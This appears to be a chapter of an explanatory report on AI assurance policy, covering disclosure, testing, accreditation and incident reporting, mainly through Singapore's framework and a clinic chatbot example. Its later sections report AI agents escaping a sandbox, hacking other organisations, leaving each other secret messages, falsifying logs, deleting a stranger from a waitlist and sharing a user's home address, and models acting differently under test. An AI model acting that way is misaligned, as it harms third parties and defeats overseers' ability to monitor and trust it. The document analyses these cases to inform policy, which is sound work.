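Disclosure is meant to help people decide when to rely on a system by telling them its strengths and weaknesses. This works only if they notice the information, it is accurate and relevant, and a better option is available. For example, a patient who reads that she should ask a pharmacist can benefit only if she can reach one.

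IMDA accepts that consumers rarely read terms of service and privacy policies, so it wants the card to be short, easy to scan and hard to miss. That should help, but a safety statement shown at first use comes too early for someone who asks about ibuprofen three weeks later. A warning in the chatbot's reply would be more useful. IMDA's optional suggestions come close to this, as they include describing whether a chatbot responds differently to high-risk questions, for instance by referring users to a professional.

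A card can still help when few users read it. A journalist could compare the clinic's promises with the chatbot's behaviour, and a health regulator could ask why they differ. This is IMDA's accountability argument, and it is the better defence of disclosure because it needs only a few determined readers to check the clinic's claims, rather than every patient.

Critics can also object that deployers choose what to disclose. The clinic could describe its privacy controls at length and never mention drug combinations. IMDA replies that deployers know their chatbots and users best, and that the four questions set a common minimum. Deployers do know their chatbots best, but they also have the most to lose from publishing the chatbots' faults. The clinic could still meet the minimum by disclosing a harmless weakness. Readers also cannot confirm the claimed test results, so outside testers should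 check them.

The remaining objection is that full detail would help attackers, who could learn to get round a safety filter if a company published its exact rules. IMDA therefore advises deployers to explain what protections exist and how well they work, without revealing how the protections are built. This suits the clinic, because a warning about missed drug combinations helps patients and is of little use to an attacker.

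Public disclosure works less well when knowing about a weakness is enough to exploit it. If a chatbot's safeguards often failed in Khmer, parents would want to know, but the same information would help someone looking for harmful instructions. The company could warn the public that the chatbot is unsuitable for children in that language and give the details only to a regulator. The 2024 framework already recommends greater disclosure to governments for models that pose potentially high risks. Without disclosure to a regulator, a company could cite security to hide an embarrassing fault from everyone.

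A basic limit of labelling is that the origin of a text is a poor guide to whether it is true. The rules may require a label on an accurate leaflet written by AI but not on a false one written by a person. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, argues that the EU's rules can improve transparency but cannot alone address wider threats such as foreign interference. For a patient reading about warfarin, the most useful information is whether a qualified person checked the article, which neither a watermark nor a C2PA record is designed to show.

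## Testing and third-party assurance

According to the clinic's improved info card, its chatbot missed four dangerous drug combinations out of 100. A patient has only the clinic's word for that figure and cannot tell whether 100 questions were enough. In its 2024 framework, the AI Verify Foundation separates how to test from who should do the testing. A good method is of limited use if the tester has a reason to hide the results, and even an honest tester can mislead people by accident if the method is poor.

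### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

Assurance is evidence about a system that somebody gathers and reports so that others can rely on it. Different forms of assurance support different conclusions.

| Activity | What happens | What an outsider can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Somebody measures what a model or application does | How it performed on those tests, on that date |
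| Audit | An auditor compares a system or company with stated criteria, using records as well as tests | Whether it met the criteria, as far as the auditor could see |
| Certification | A body confirms in writing that a product, process, person or company meets a standard | That it met the standard when the body checked |
| Accreditation | An authority confirms that a testing or certifying body is competent | That the body can do a stated kind of work |

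For example, UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, has accredited the standards body BSI to certify companies' AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. If BSI then certified the clinic's vendor, a patient would know that a competent body had checked how the vendor manages its AI work, but the certification would not cover the chatbot's answers.

People often confuse certification with accreditation. GovInsider's headline *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026), for example, describes a scheme that accredits the firms. Neither term means that anyone has approved the chatbots those firms test.

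### Benchmarks and red teaming

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a method for scoring the answers. Because every model gets the same questions, a vendor can use a medical benchmark to compare models before choosing one. The score is less useful for predicting how a model will perform in a clinic, because benchmark questions tend to be clear and complete, while patients misspell drug names and leave out symptoms. The model may also have seen the answers during training.

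In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and try to make a system fail. A red-teamer might tell the clinic's chatbot that she is a doctor, call ibuprofen by a brand name, or mention warfarin ten messages before asking about back pain. A single success proves that the failure can happen, but not how often ordinary patients would encounter it, because the tester went looking for it. Finding no failures is even weaker evidence, since the testers may have lacked time or skill.

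A deployer needs a representative set of questions to estimate how often a chatbot fails, and red teaming to find failures that nobody anticipated. Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's open-source platform for testing language models, supports both.

### Testing a model or an application

A developer can test its model thoroughly and still know little about a clinic's chatbot built on it, because the chatbot adds instructions, a library of leaflets and perhaps a filter. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives context and complexity as the two reasons why applications need their own tests. Context matters because a hospital can tolerate far fewer false answers than an internal helpdesk. Complexity matters because each connection to an existing database or process is another place where something can break.

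Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported interim results from a study of chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit had commissioned the research from the firm Dewey Digital. The researchers put popular questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers on voting had such faults, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

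Claude's figure may not reflect what voters saw. NPR reported in November that part of the test used Anthropic's developer interface, which lets other companies' software send questions directly to a model. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there. The nonprofit said it got comparable results through Claude's web interface.

Some companies put election safeguards in the application instead of the model. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, ChatGPT was to display voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works when Americans asked about it. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that in 2024 Anthropic announced a trial in which election questions to Claude would trigger a pop-up linking to the same nonprofit's website. A tester who used only the developer interface would miss such a pop-up. Proof News'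 *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information* already included a warning that developer interfaces may perform differently from chatbots.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but the nonprofit's web results are evidence against it. The two sides could settle this by asking the same questions through the website and the developer interface on the same day and publishing both sets of answers. Even if the website did much better, the developer interface results would matter to a company that built a voter guide on Claude, because its users might not get Anthropic's safeguards.

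Other tests of voting information produced very different figures, partly because they counted different things as failures. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the disinformation research group ISD, found that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Most of these left something out, such as a deadline. ISD judged that 12% of all answers could meaningfully mislead someone. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark put Election Day on 4 November, a day late.

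States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) examined the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Google's AI. According to CyberScoop, follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan found no errors from either. However, when the testers asked ChatGPT who was running in primaries for governor, its list was incomplete 88.9% of the time. A list that omits a voter's preferred candidate serves that voter badly, even if it contains no false statement. An error rate means little unless the tester also publishes the questions, how they accessed the system and what they counted as an error.

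### Singapore's pilot

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to find out how organisations test applications in practice. They paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including Germany, Taiwan and the US.

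The organisers required technical tests of the whole application, not checks on whether a company had followed its own procedures. The application had to be live or on its way to going live, and the tester could not be the organisation that built or deployed it. For example, the testing firm AIDX examined an assistant on HealthHub, Singapore's public health portal, and Softserve tested software that summarises medical reports at Changi General Hospital.

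Participants rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in applications open to the public. Most wrote test questions for their own application, and many added red teaming or simulated unusual situations. The AI Verify Foundation drew four recommendations from their experience:

1. Decide which risks matter in the application's own setting, and design tests for those.
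2. Expect to create test data, because nobody has a suitable set ready.
3. Check the steps inside the application as well as the final answer.
4. Use language models to grade answers, but calibrate them against human judgement.

The third would have helped the clinic, because two different faults can produce the same bad answer. If the chatbot retrieves the right leaflet but its answer doesn't reflect the warning in it, the vendor needs to change the model or its instructions. If the chatbot never retrieves the leaflet, the vendor needs to fix the search.

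The last recommendation is a compromise, because people cannot read every answer in a large test and a grading model can share the blind spots of the model it grades. According to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, IMDA and the foundation said human experts were essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting results.

The pilot is good evidence of what testers do, but only weak evidence that their work makes applications safer. Participants volunteered, and the organisers did not set out to compare tested applications with untested ones. Only five of the 17 applications served customers or citizens, and people checked the output in most cases. A chatbot that answers patients without human supervision is a harder case than most of those in the pilot.

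### The starter kits and the draft international standard

The foundation continued the work as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. GovInsider reported that by May 2026 it had tested 30 applications, including AI agents, from 14 sectors.

In January 2026, IMDA also released a starter kit based on the lessons, with voluntary guidelines for testing applications built on language models. The consultation version covered hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*. A tester using it at the clinic would check whether the chatbot invents medical advice, produces offensive or dangerous replies, reveals another patient's details, or can be tricked.

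A second kit, for AI agents, followed on 14 October. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that IMDA consulted government agencies and more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. Testers identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and activity logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. The logs are important because an agent can reach the right result in the wrong way. If the clinic's agent opened another patient's file before booking the correct appointment, a tester who checked only the booking would pass it.

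Singapore wants other countries to adopt common methods too. In April 2026, EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* presented ISO/IEC 42119-8 as the first international standard for testing generative AI. The standard builds on AI Verify, the first starter kit and the sandbox, and should make test results easier to reproduce and compare, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems*.

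ISO/IEC 42119-8 is still a draft, so a vendor that advertises compliance with it today is claiming to meet a text that can still change. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, gives September 2025 as the start date. In mid-2026 ISO listed the project as an approved work item for which a working group had prepared a draft. The document is due to become a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is not yet ready for a full international standard. It covers only systems that take text and produce text, which leaves out image generators and voice assistants.

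### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the clinic's vendor improves the chatbot, and the pharmacist then asks it 300 new questions about dangerous combinations. Even if it gives the right warning every time, it may still fail sometimes.

If the chatbot fails on a proportion p of such questions, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly take the failure rate that would make this chance 5% as the upper bound:

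(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, a chatbot that answered 10,000 such questions a year would get about 100 wrong. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean tests.

A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The pharmacist's first result, four misses in 100, is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 10%, so the info card should have stated that range. If the vendor corrects one failure and reruns the same 300 questions, it cannot claim the 1% bound, because it has adjusted the chatbot to fit the test.

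The formula assumes that the tests are independent. If the pharmacist asked about 30 combinations in ten different wordings each, the 300 answers could provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests, with a bound near 10%.

The questions must also resemble those that people will ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 0.51% of US conversations on its consumer app concerned elections or voting. A random sample of 300 conversations would contain one or two of them, so finding no problems in the sample would provide almost no evidence about voting advice. Testing only in English can also miss failures in other languages. In the study by Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

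The calculation does not hold for an adversary, who picks the questions most likely to cause a failure and can keep trying. If each attempt to get round a safeguard had a 0.1% chance of success, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also learn from their failures, which improves their odds.

The bound applies only to the version that the pharmacist tested, and it may not hold if the vendor switches to a new model or rewrites the chatbot's instructions. Grading errors also weaken the bound. If the pharmacist used a grading model that missed half of all failures, 300 tests with no recorded failures would support a bound of 2% instead of 1%. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems* quotes an expert report that found this had become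 more common.

Testing also becomes impractical for very rare harms. To show that a chatbot causes a certain disaster in fewer than one conversation in a million, a vendor would need about 3 million test conversations in which the disaster never occurs. The vendor would do better to remove the chatbot's ability to cause the disaster, for instance by not letting it change prescriptions.

### Singapore's accredited testers

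A small clinic cannot easily judge whether a testing firm has the necessary knowledge. The AI Verify Foundation launched its AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 14 October 2026 to help with choosing a firm. The programme began with five firms: Resaro, Vulcan, PwC Singapore, AIDX Tech and Knovel Engineering. All five took part in the 2025 pilot, and together they worked on nine of the 17 applications the foundation listed.

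The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out what a firm has to show:

- technical competence in the specific testing services it offers, which assessors check against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit
- a relevant track record and a commitment to doing business in Singapore
- sound finances
- enough staff and capacity to do the work
- a match between the business it advertises and what it can do

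Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, explained in AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) that it covers particular skills and does not qualify a firm to test every kind of AI system. A clinic should therefore check what a firm's accreditation covers before hiring it.

The foundation states that it does not guarantee that a system tested by an accredited firm is safe. An assessment covers an agreed set of risks at one point in time. It excludes later updates, emergent risks, differences in how customers deploy the system, and risks from connecting it to other companies' systems. The customer remains responsible for accepting any remaining risk.

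These exclusions are stated openly, but they conflict with one reason the foundation launched the pilot, which is that connecting a model to existing data and software creates new ways to fail. If an accredited firm tests the clinic's chatbot separately from the appointment system it will use, the clinic could have no evidence about those failures. The clinic should name those connections in the contract and ask the firm to test them.

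### Why Britain started with people

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market but described the quality of their services as unclear. It also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could lead to harm.

The government considered professional certification or registration for individual testers, certification of testing processes, and accreditation of firms. It chose to begin with individuals. A consortium would write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills the work requires, and map the information testers need from their customers. A formal register or certificate would come later. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

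It put off the other two options because it thought the market was immature and too few technical standards existed. Certifying a process can also suggest that experts agree on the right method when they do not, and can discourage firms from updating it. In cybersecurity, certification under one international scheme took an average of six months to a year, and many firms decided it cost too much.

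Singapore has avoided some of these problems by making accreditation free, limiting it to specific skills and requiring firms to renew it every year. It is still affected by the shortage of standards, and assesses firms against guidelines that IMDA wrote itself. Even so, Singapore's approach is more useful to a clinic that needs a tester this year. A British code of ethics may improve the profession over time, but it will not help the clinic identify a firm that can test a medical chatbot. Singapore should be ready to change its criteria once an international standard exists, even if some of the first five firms have to change how they work.

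### Who pays, who may publish and who gets access

A competent tester may still lack independence. A testing firm has a reason to choose easy questions if the vendor pays for the test and decides whether to rehire it. The UK government defines accreditation as confirming that an organisation works "competently, impartially, and consistently". The criteria Singapore published before its launch cover competence and capacity in some detail but do not mention impartiality.

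Singapore's free accreditation removes one conflict of interest, because the foundation loses no income when it rejects a firm. But the foundation also offers to introduce accredited firms to customers, and it wants the market to grow. It could protect its credibility by barring firms from testing systems they helped to build and making them disclose how much they earn from each customer. These rules would matter most for firms that sell consulting as well as testing.

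The organisations behind the voting studies did not need the chatbot companies' money or permission, so they could name the products that did badly and publish the error rates. But they could see only the answers, so they could not tell whether a mistake came from the model, the search tool or a missing safeguard. A firm hired by the deployer can investigate the cause, but the deployer may keep the report private. Even in Singapore's pilot, the published list describes two deployers only as "Confidential" and a third as a "High-tech Manufacturer".

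Even honest tests can mislead if the vendor chooses which results to publish. Suppose the clinic's chatbot fails on 1% of questions about drug combinations. It has about a 37% chance of passing a 100-question test without a mistake. If the vendor commissions three such tests from three honest firms, the chance that at least one finds no mistakes is about 75%, and the vendor can publish only that one. The clinic can prevent this by asking for the results of every test of the current version, including tests the vendor stopped early. A public register where companies had to list each test before seeing any results would protect everyone else.

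Access to the system is usually the hardest thing for a third-party tester to secure. The UK government describes a range of access, from reading a company's documents to examining the inner workings of a system ("white box" access). Companies worry about exposing trade secrets or weakening their security, and some do not know what a tester needs. Secure enclaves can help by letting an evaluator work with a system without taking away the confidential parts. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have piloted them.

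Evaluators also depend on employees who can tell them where to look, and a dispute at OpenAI has shown how fragile that help can be. OpenAI had brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust".

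OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason. OpenAI said that an investigation had found that the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said that the company cited how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials. They feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged staff from speaking openly about safety.

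OpenAI has not said publicly which information it believes the researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets, and an outside investigation does not entitle its staff to share everything. But the dismissals could weaken future evaluations even if they were justified, because employees who do not know what they are allowed to share may say nothing. Before an evaluation begins, the company and the evaluator should agree in writing on what staff may share, and name someone outside the management chain who can rule quickly on doubtful cases.

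## Security and incident reporting

Even an independent tester with full access will miss some faults, which emerge only when people use the system. How a fault is handled depends on who finds it, whether it has hurt anyone, and whether the finder must report it.

### Vulnerabilities, near misses and incidents

Suppose the clinic's pharmacist discovers that the chatbot does not warn warfarin patients about ibuprofen if they call ibuprofen by a brand name. This is a vulnerability, a weakness that could lead to harm. If a patient doesn't get the warning but asks a pharmacist before taking a tablet, it is a near miss. If she takes the tablets, it is an incident if she gets a nosebleed that soon stops, and a serious incident if she ends up in hospital.

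A vendor can learn as much about a fault from a near miss as from an incident that puts someone in hospital, because only luck and caution separate the two. Many reporting rules still leave near misses out. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of rights. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard". OpenAI's pause in September 2026 followed a near miss of this kind, in which a research model gained limited internet access. In its 2024 framework, the AI Verify Foundation said that defining "severe AI incidents" was key to formal reporting, but did not define them.

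Public databases collect incidents so that developers can learn from each other's failures. The two best known, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, depend heavily on news coverage and therefore miss most of what happens inside laboratories. By July 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped containment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that nobody in government could say how often this had happened at companies that did not disclose it. Chee reports that Meta and Google soon said their agents, too, had hacked other organisations.

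### Practices borrowed from cybersecurity

Singapore's framework takes several practices from cybersecurity, including security by design, which means building protection into every stage of development instead of adding it at the end. For example, the clinic's vendor could decide at the start that the chatbot may read medicine leaflets but not patient records.

A researcher who finds a flaw in a product tells its maker privately, and the maker then has a disclosure window, typically 90 days, to fix the flaw before it becomes public. The delay protects customers, and the deadline discourages the maker from ignoring the problem. Some companies also pay researchers for the flaws they find.

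Once a flaw is public, it can go on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a shared list that the nonprofit MITRE manages. Each flaw has its own entry, so a hospital and its software supplier know they are discussing the same one. MITRE also keeps a database of the tactics adversaries use against AI systems.

Organisations can exchange more sensitive warnings through Information Sharing and Analysis Centres, which are trusted bodies that usually serve one sector. The AI Verify Foundation suggests that companies report AI incidents to similar centres. In October 2026, IMDA announced a taskforce of more than 20 leaders and experts whose work will include sharing intelligence on new attack techniques. According to AsiaOne, the taskforce is expected to publish guidelines in the first half of 2027.

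### Flaws without patches

The AI Verify Foundation recommends that AI developers handle flaws as software companies do, by assessing them, patching them and then publishing them. This works for the ordinary software around a model, such as a chatbot's login page, because a programmer can correct the faulty code and send the correction to every customer.

When a chatbot fails to warn a patient about ibuprofen, no single line of code is responsible. The developer can train the model further or add a filter, but the failure may only become rarer, and it may return when a patient words the question differently. Further training can also change other behaviour, so the vendor would have to test the chatbot again.

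Publishing the details of a flaw after 90 days may help attackers if nobody can fully fix it by then, but a clinic cannot guard against a fault its chatbot inherited from the model unless it knows about the fault. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to warn deployers privately first, with advice on safeguards, and publish a general description later. This would not work well for open-weight models, whose developers may not know which deployers to warn.

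Shared lists of vulnerabilities are also harder to maintain for models than for other software. A CVE entry names a product and the affected versions. But two researchers who get dangerous advice from a model by asking different questions may have found the same weakness or two separate ones, and the same question may work on several companies' models. A useful entry would have to describe the behaviour and record how often each model showed it in a specified test.

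### Protecting the model and containing it

Attackers can also target the model itself. Firewalls and similar defences restrict how computers communicate and look for known patterns, but the AI Verify Foundation notes that they work poorly on long, varied conversations. A chatbot has to accept almost any sentence, and it receives its operator's instructions and other people's text in the same form, so hostile instructions can come from a document it consults as well as from a user. Input filters catch some of these instructions, but it is safer to assume that some will get through and to limit what the chatbot can do, for example by withholding access to patient records so that it cannot reveal them.

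A model's weights need protection from theft and tampering. A thief could run a stolen model without the developer's safeguards, and an attacker could alter the weights to plant behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Developers can digitally sign the weight file, as C2PA tools sign pictures, so that vendors can detect later changes. A signature would not reveal poisoned training data or safeguards weakened before signing.

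The software libraries and connectors around a model form a supply chain with its own risks. If the vendor keeps a list of every component and its version, it can check within minutes whether a newly published flaw affects the clinic.

Since 2026, developers have also had to think about protecting other organisations from their own models. OpenAI had switched off the safety filters on the models involved in the Hugging Face attack to measure how well they could hack. According to KQED, it confined the models to a test environment whose only route to the internet was one internal service, and they escaped through an unknown flaw in that service. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in such environments and gives models stored copies of web pages instead.

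### Reporting rules compared

The rules below differ most in how much harm has to occur before a company must report.

| Rules | Reportable events | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days at most, with shorter limits for deaths and critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Law, but the EU has postponed most high-risk rules until December 2027 or later |
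| EU code for general-purpose models | Similar harms from the most advanced models, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The European Commission's AI Office | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty that began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophe | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); for imminent danger, a suitable authority | In force since 1 January 2026 |
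| New York's RAISE Act | Largely as in California | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| OECD common reporting framework | AI incidents and hazards | None | Whichever body adopts the framework | Voluntary |

The OECD's framework is a standard incident reporting form with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses it. It is meant to let authorities compare reports from different countries, but it does not require companies to file them.

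SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident, which ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

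A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The deception category does not require harm, but excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out.

The Hugging Face attack was an early test of these definitions. Around 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, trying to steal the answers to the cybersecurity evaluation they were taking. On 10 August 2026, a Cal OES official told state legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, so only deception could have triggered the duty to report.

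METR reported some evidence of deception in late August, after the official's testimony, saying that the agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. KQED states that the law excludes OpenAI's kind of evaluation. This is debatable, because the exclusion is for tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. Even if the exclusion did not apply, OpenAI would have had to report the deception only if it also showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law gives no measure for that.

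The high threshold was a political choice. A California Senate press release about an earlier version of the bill gave major cyberattacks and loss of control as examples of reportable incidents. Amendments then limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the law's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. In New York, the bill the legislature passed in June 2025 covered certain events that only showed an increased risk of critical harm, but later amendments brought the law close to California's.

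The politics have since changed. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wanted a stronger version of a law it had once opposed. In State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom cited agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols. In November, his office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

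### Three agents and a missing duty to report

When IMDA launched its agent testing kit in October 2026, its chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, cited three recent cases of agents behaving in unintended ways.

In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal and accessed non-public data. The agent was researching public spending on medicines during internal work at OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). The agent did not reach individuals' medical records. OpenAI found the breach in mid-August but did not notify the agency until 10 September, when it emailed a generic inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach to the public almost two weeks later. OpenAI apologised and said it had wanted to investigate first and give a full account.

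An Australian man named Andrew asked OpenClaw, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude, to book him into a popular morning gym class. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the agent found a flaw in the gym's booking system that let it reserve classes months early, and that it also removed another person from a waitlist. Andrew had not asked for this. The agent said it could not put the person back, according to *Avustralya'da yapay zeka, kullanıcısını spor dersine kaydetmek için başka birini listeden sildi* (Demir, 2026).

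In Canada, Matt Robb let Meta's Muse agent sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. The agent agreed to a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup without his knowledge. When the buyer arrived late at night, the agent told him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, according to Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*.

None of the three cases happened in the EU, so the table treats each as if it had happened where the rules apply. It also treats the RAISE Act as already in force.

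| Rules | Government data | Gym waitlist | Home address |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No; not a high-risk system | No; not a high-risk system | No; not a high-risk system |
| EU code | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably not; the breach was minor | Arguable, as a breach of privacy rights |
| SB 53 | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| OECD framework | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

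The government case is the one most likely to require a report under the EU code, although the agent had not been released and it is unclear how far the duty covers unreleased models. A five-day deadline would have required a report by about 20 August, three weeks before OpenAI wrote to the agency. It would not have shortened the two months OpenAI took to notice the breach, because every deadline in these rules depends on the company knowing what happened. A company that does not check its agents' logs may not find the incidents it would have to report.

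It is unclear who would report the gym case. The EU and American rules require developers to report, but Anthropic might never hear about a booking made through someone else's agent software. Andrew knew what had happened but had no duty to tell anyone. The person who lost a place on the waitlist probably knew the least about it.

Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, notes that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used authority that Robb had already given it. The distinction would matter under a reporting rule that covered only malfunctions, but a rule based on harm would apply either way, because a stranger came to Robb's house without his knowledge.

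Data breach laws would not reliably fill these gaps. They usually place the duty to report on the organisation that held the data, and the Australian government did not know about its breach until OpenAI reported it. OpenAI also had no legal threshold for disclosure, so it applied its own. It decided that access to a fourth body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, did not meet its disclosure criterion because the access "seemed consistent with public access". That decision may be correct, but an outside authority should be able to check it.

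Singapore's framework is voluntary, so it would not have required a report in any of the three cases either. A better rule would require developers to report whenever their model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's system, even if no harm results. This rule would have covered the Australian breach and the attack on Hugging Face, and it is much easier to apply than a test of "materially increased" catastrophic risk.

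### Liability and noise

Companies have two reasonable objections to wider reporting. A prompt, candid report could become evidence in a lawsuit before the company understands what happened. And if the reporting threshold is too low, regulators may receive thousands of trivial reports and overlook the important ones.

Aviation offers the best answer to the concern that fear of liability discourages incident reporting. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Since 1976 pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names before sharing the lessons, and the aviation regulator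 generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days, unless they involve a crime or an accident.

California has adopted part of this model. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from public records laws, and Cal OES will publish only an anonymised annual summary, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. But Cal OES is less detached than NASA because it administers the law that companies may have broken. Anonymity is also harder with a handful of frontier developers than with thousands of pilots. If a summary described a swarm of agents attacking a software company, an informed reader could name the developer.

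Pilots usually report their own mistakes, but a company's managers may decide that nobody should report an incident. SB 53 reduces this problem by protecting employees who assess critical safety risks and report them (CalMatters, 2025).

Shared lists of flaws have been useful in cybersecurity for decades, but in 2024 the US government's vulnerability database fell thousands of entries behind in analysing new ones. AI incident reports could overwhelm a small office in the same way. The AI Verify Foundation recommends proportionate reporting, which could mean an urgent report for each serious incident and a short periodic report for near misses. In California, large developers must already send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Legislators could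 add a list of near misses to these summaries with little extra work.

Confidential reporting helps other developers learn, but it doesn't help victims who need to change passwords or check what an agent took. The law should therefore treat reports to regulators and notices to victims separately. A developer could have weeks to send regulators a full, confidential analysis, but it should have to tell the affected organisation within a day or two, even if it can only say which system its agent entered and when.

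## Safety research and public benefit

The last two dimensions of Singapore's framework, safety research and AI for public good, cover tasks that are mainly for governments. A developer can learn from an incident report that its model has failed, but may not know a reliable way to prevent the next failure. Clinics and small vendors cannot do the research needed to find one, nor can they retrain a country's workforce or teach the public to recognise faked videos.

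### The case for public money

In 2024 the AI Verify Foundation argued that existing safety techniques and testing tools did not cover every risk. One example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Someone who doesn't know that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin may prefer an answer that confidently calls the combination safe over one that correctly advises caution.

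*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model often mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

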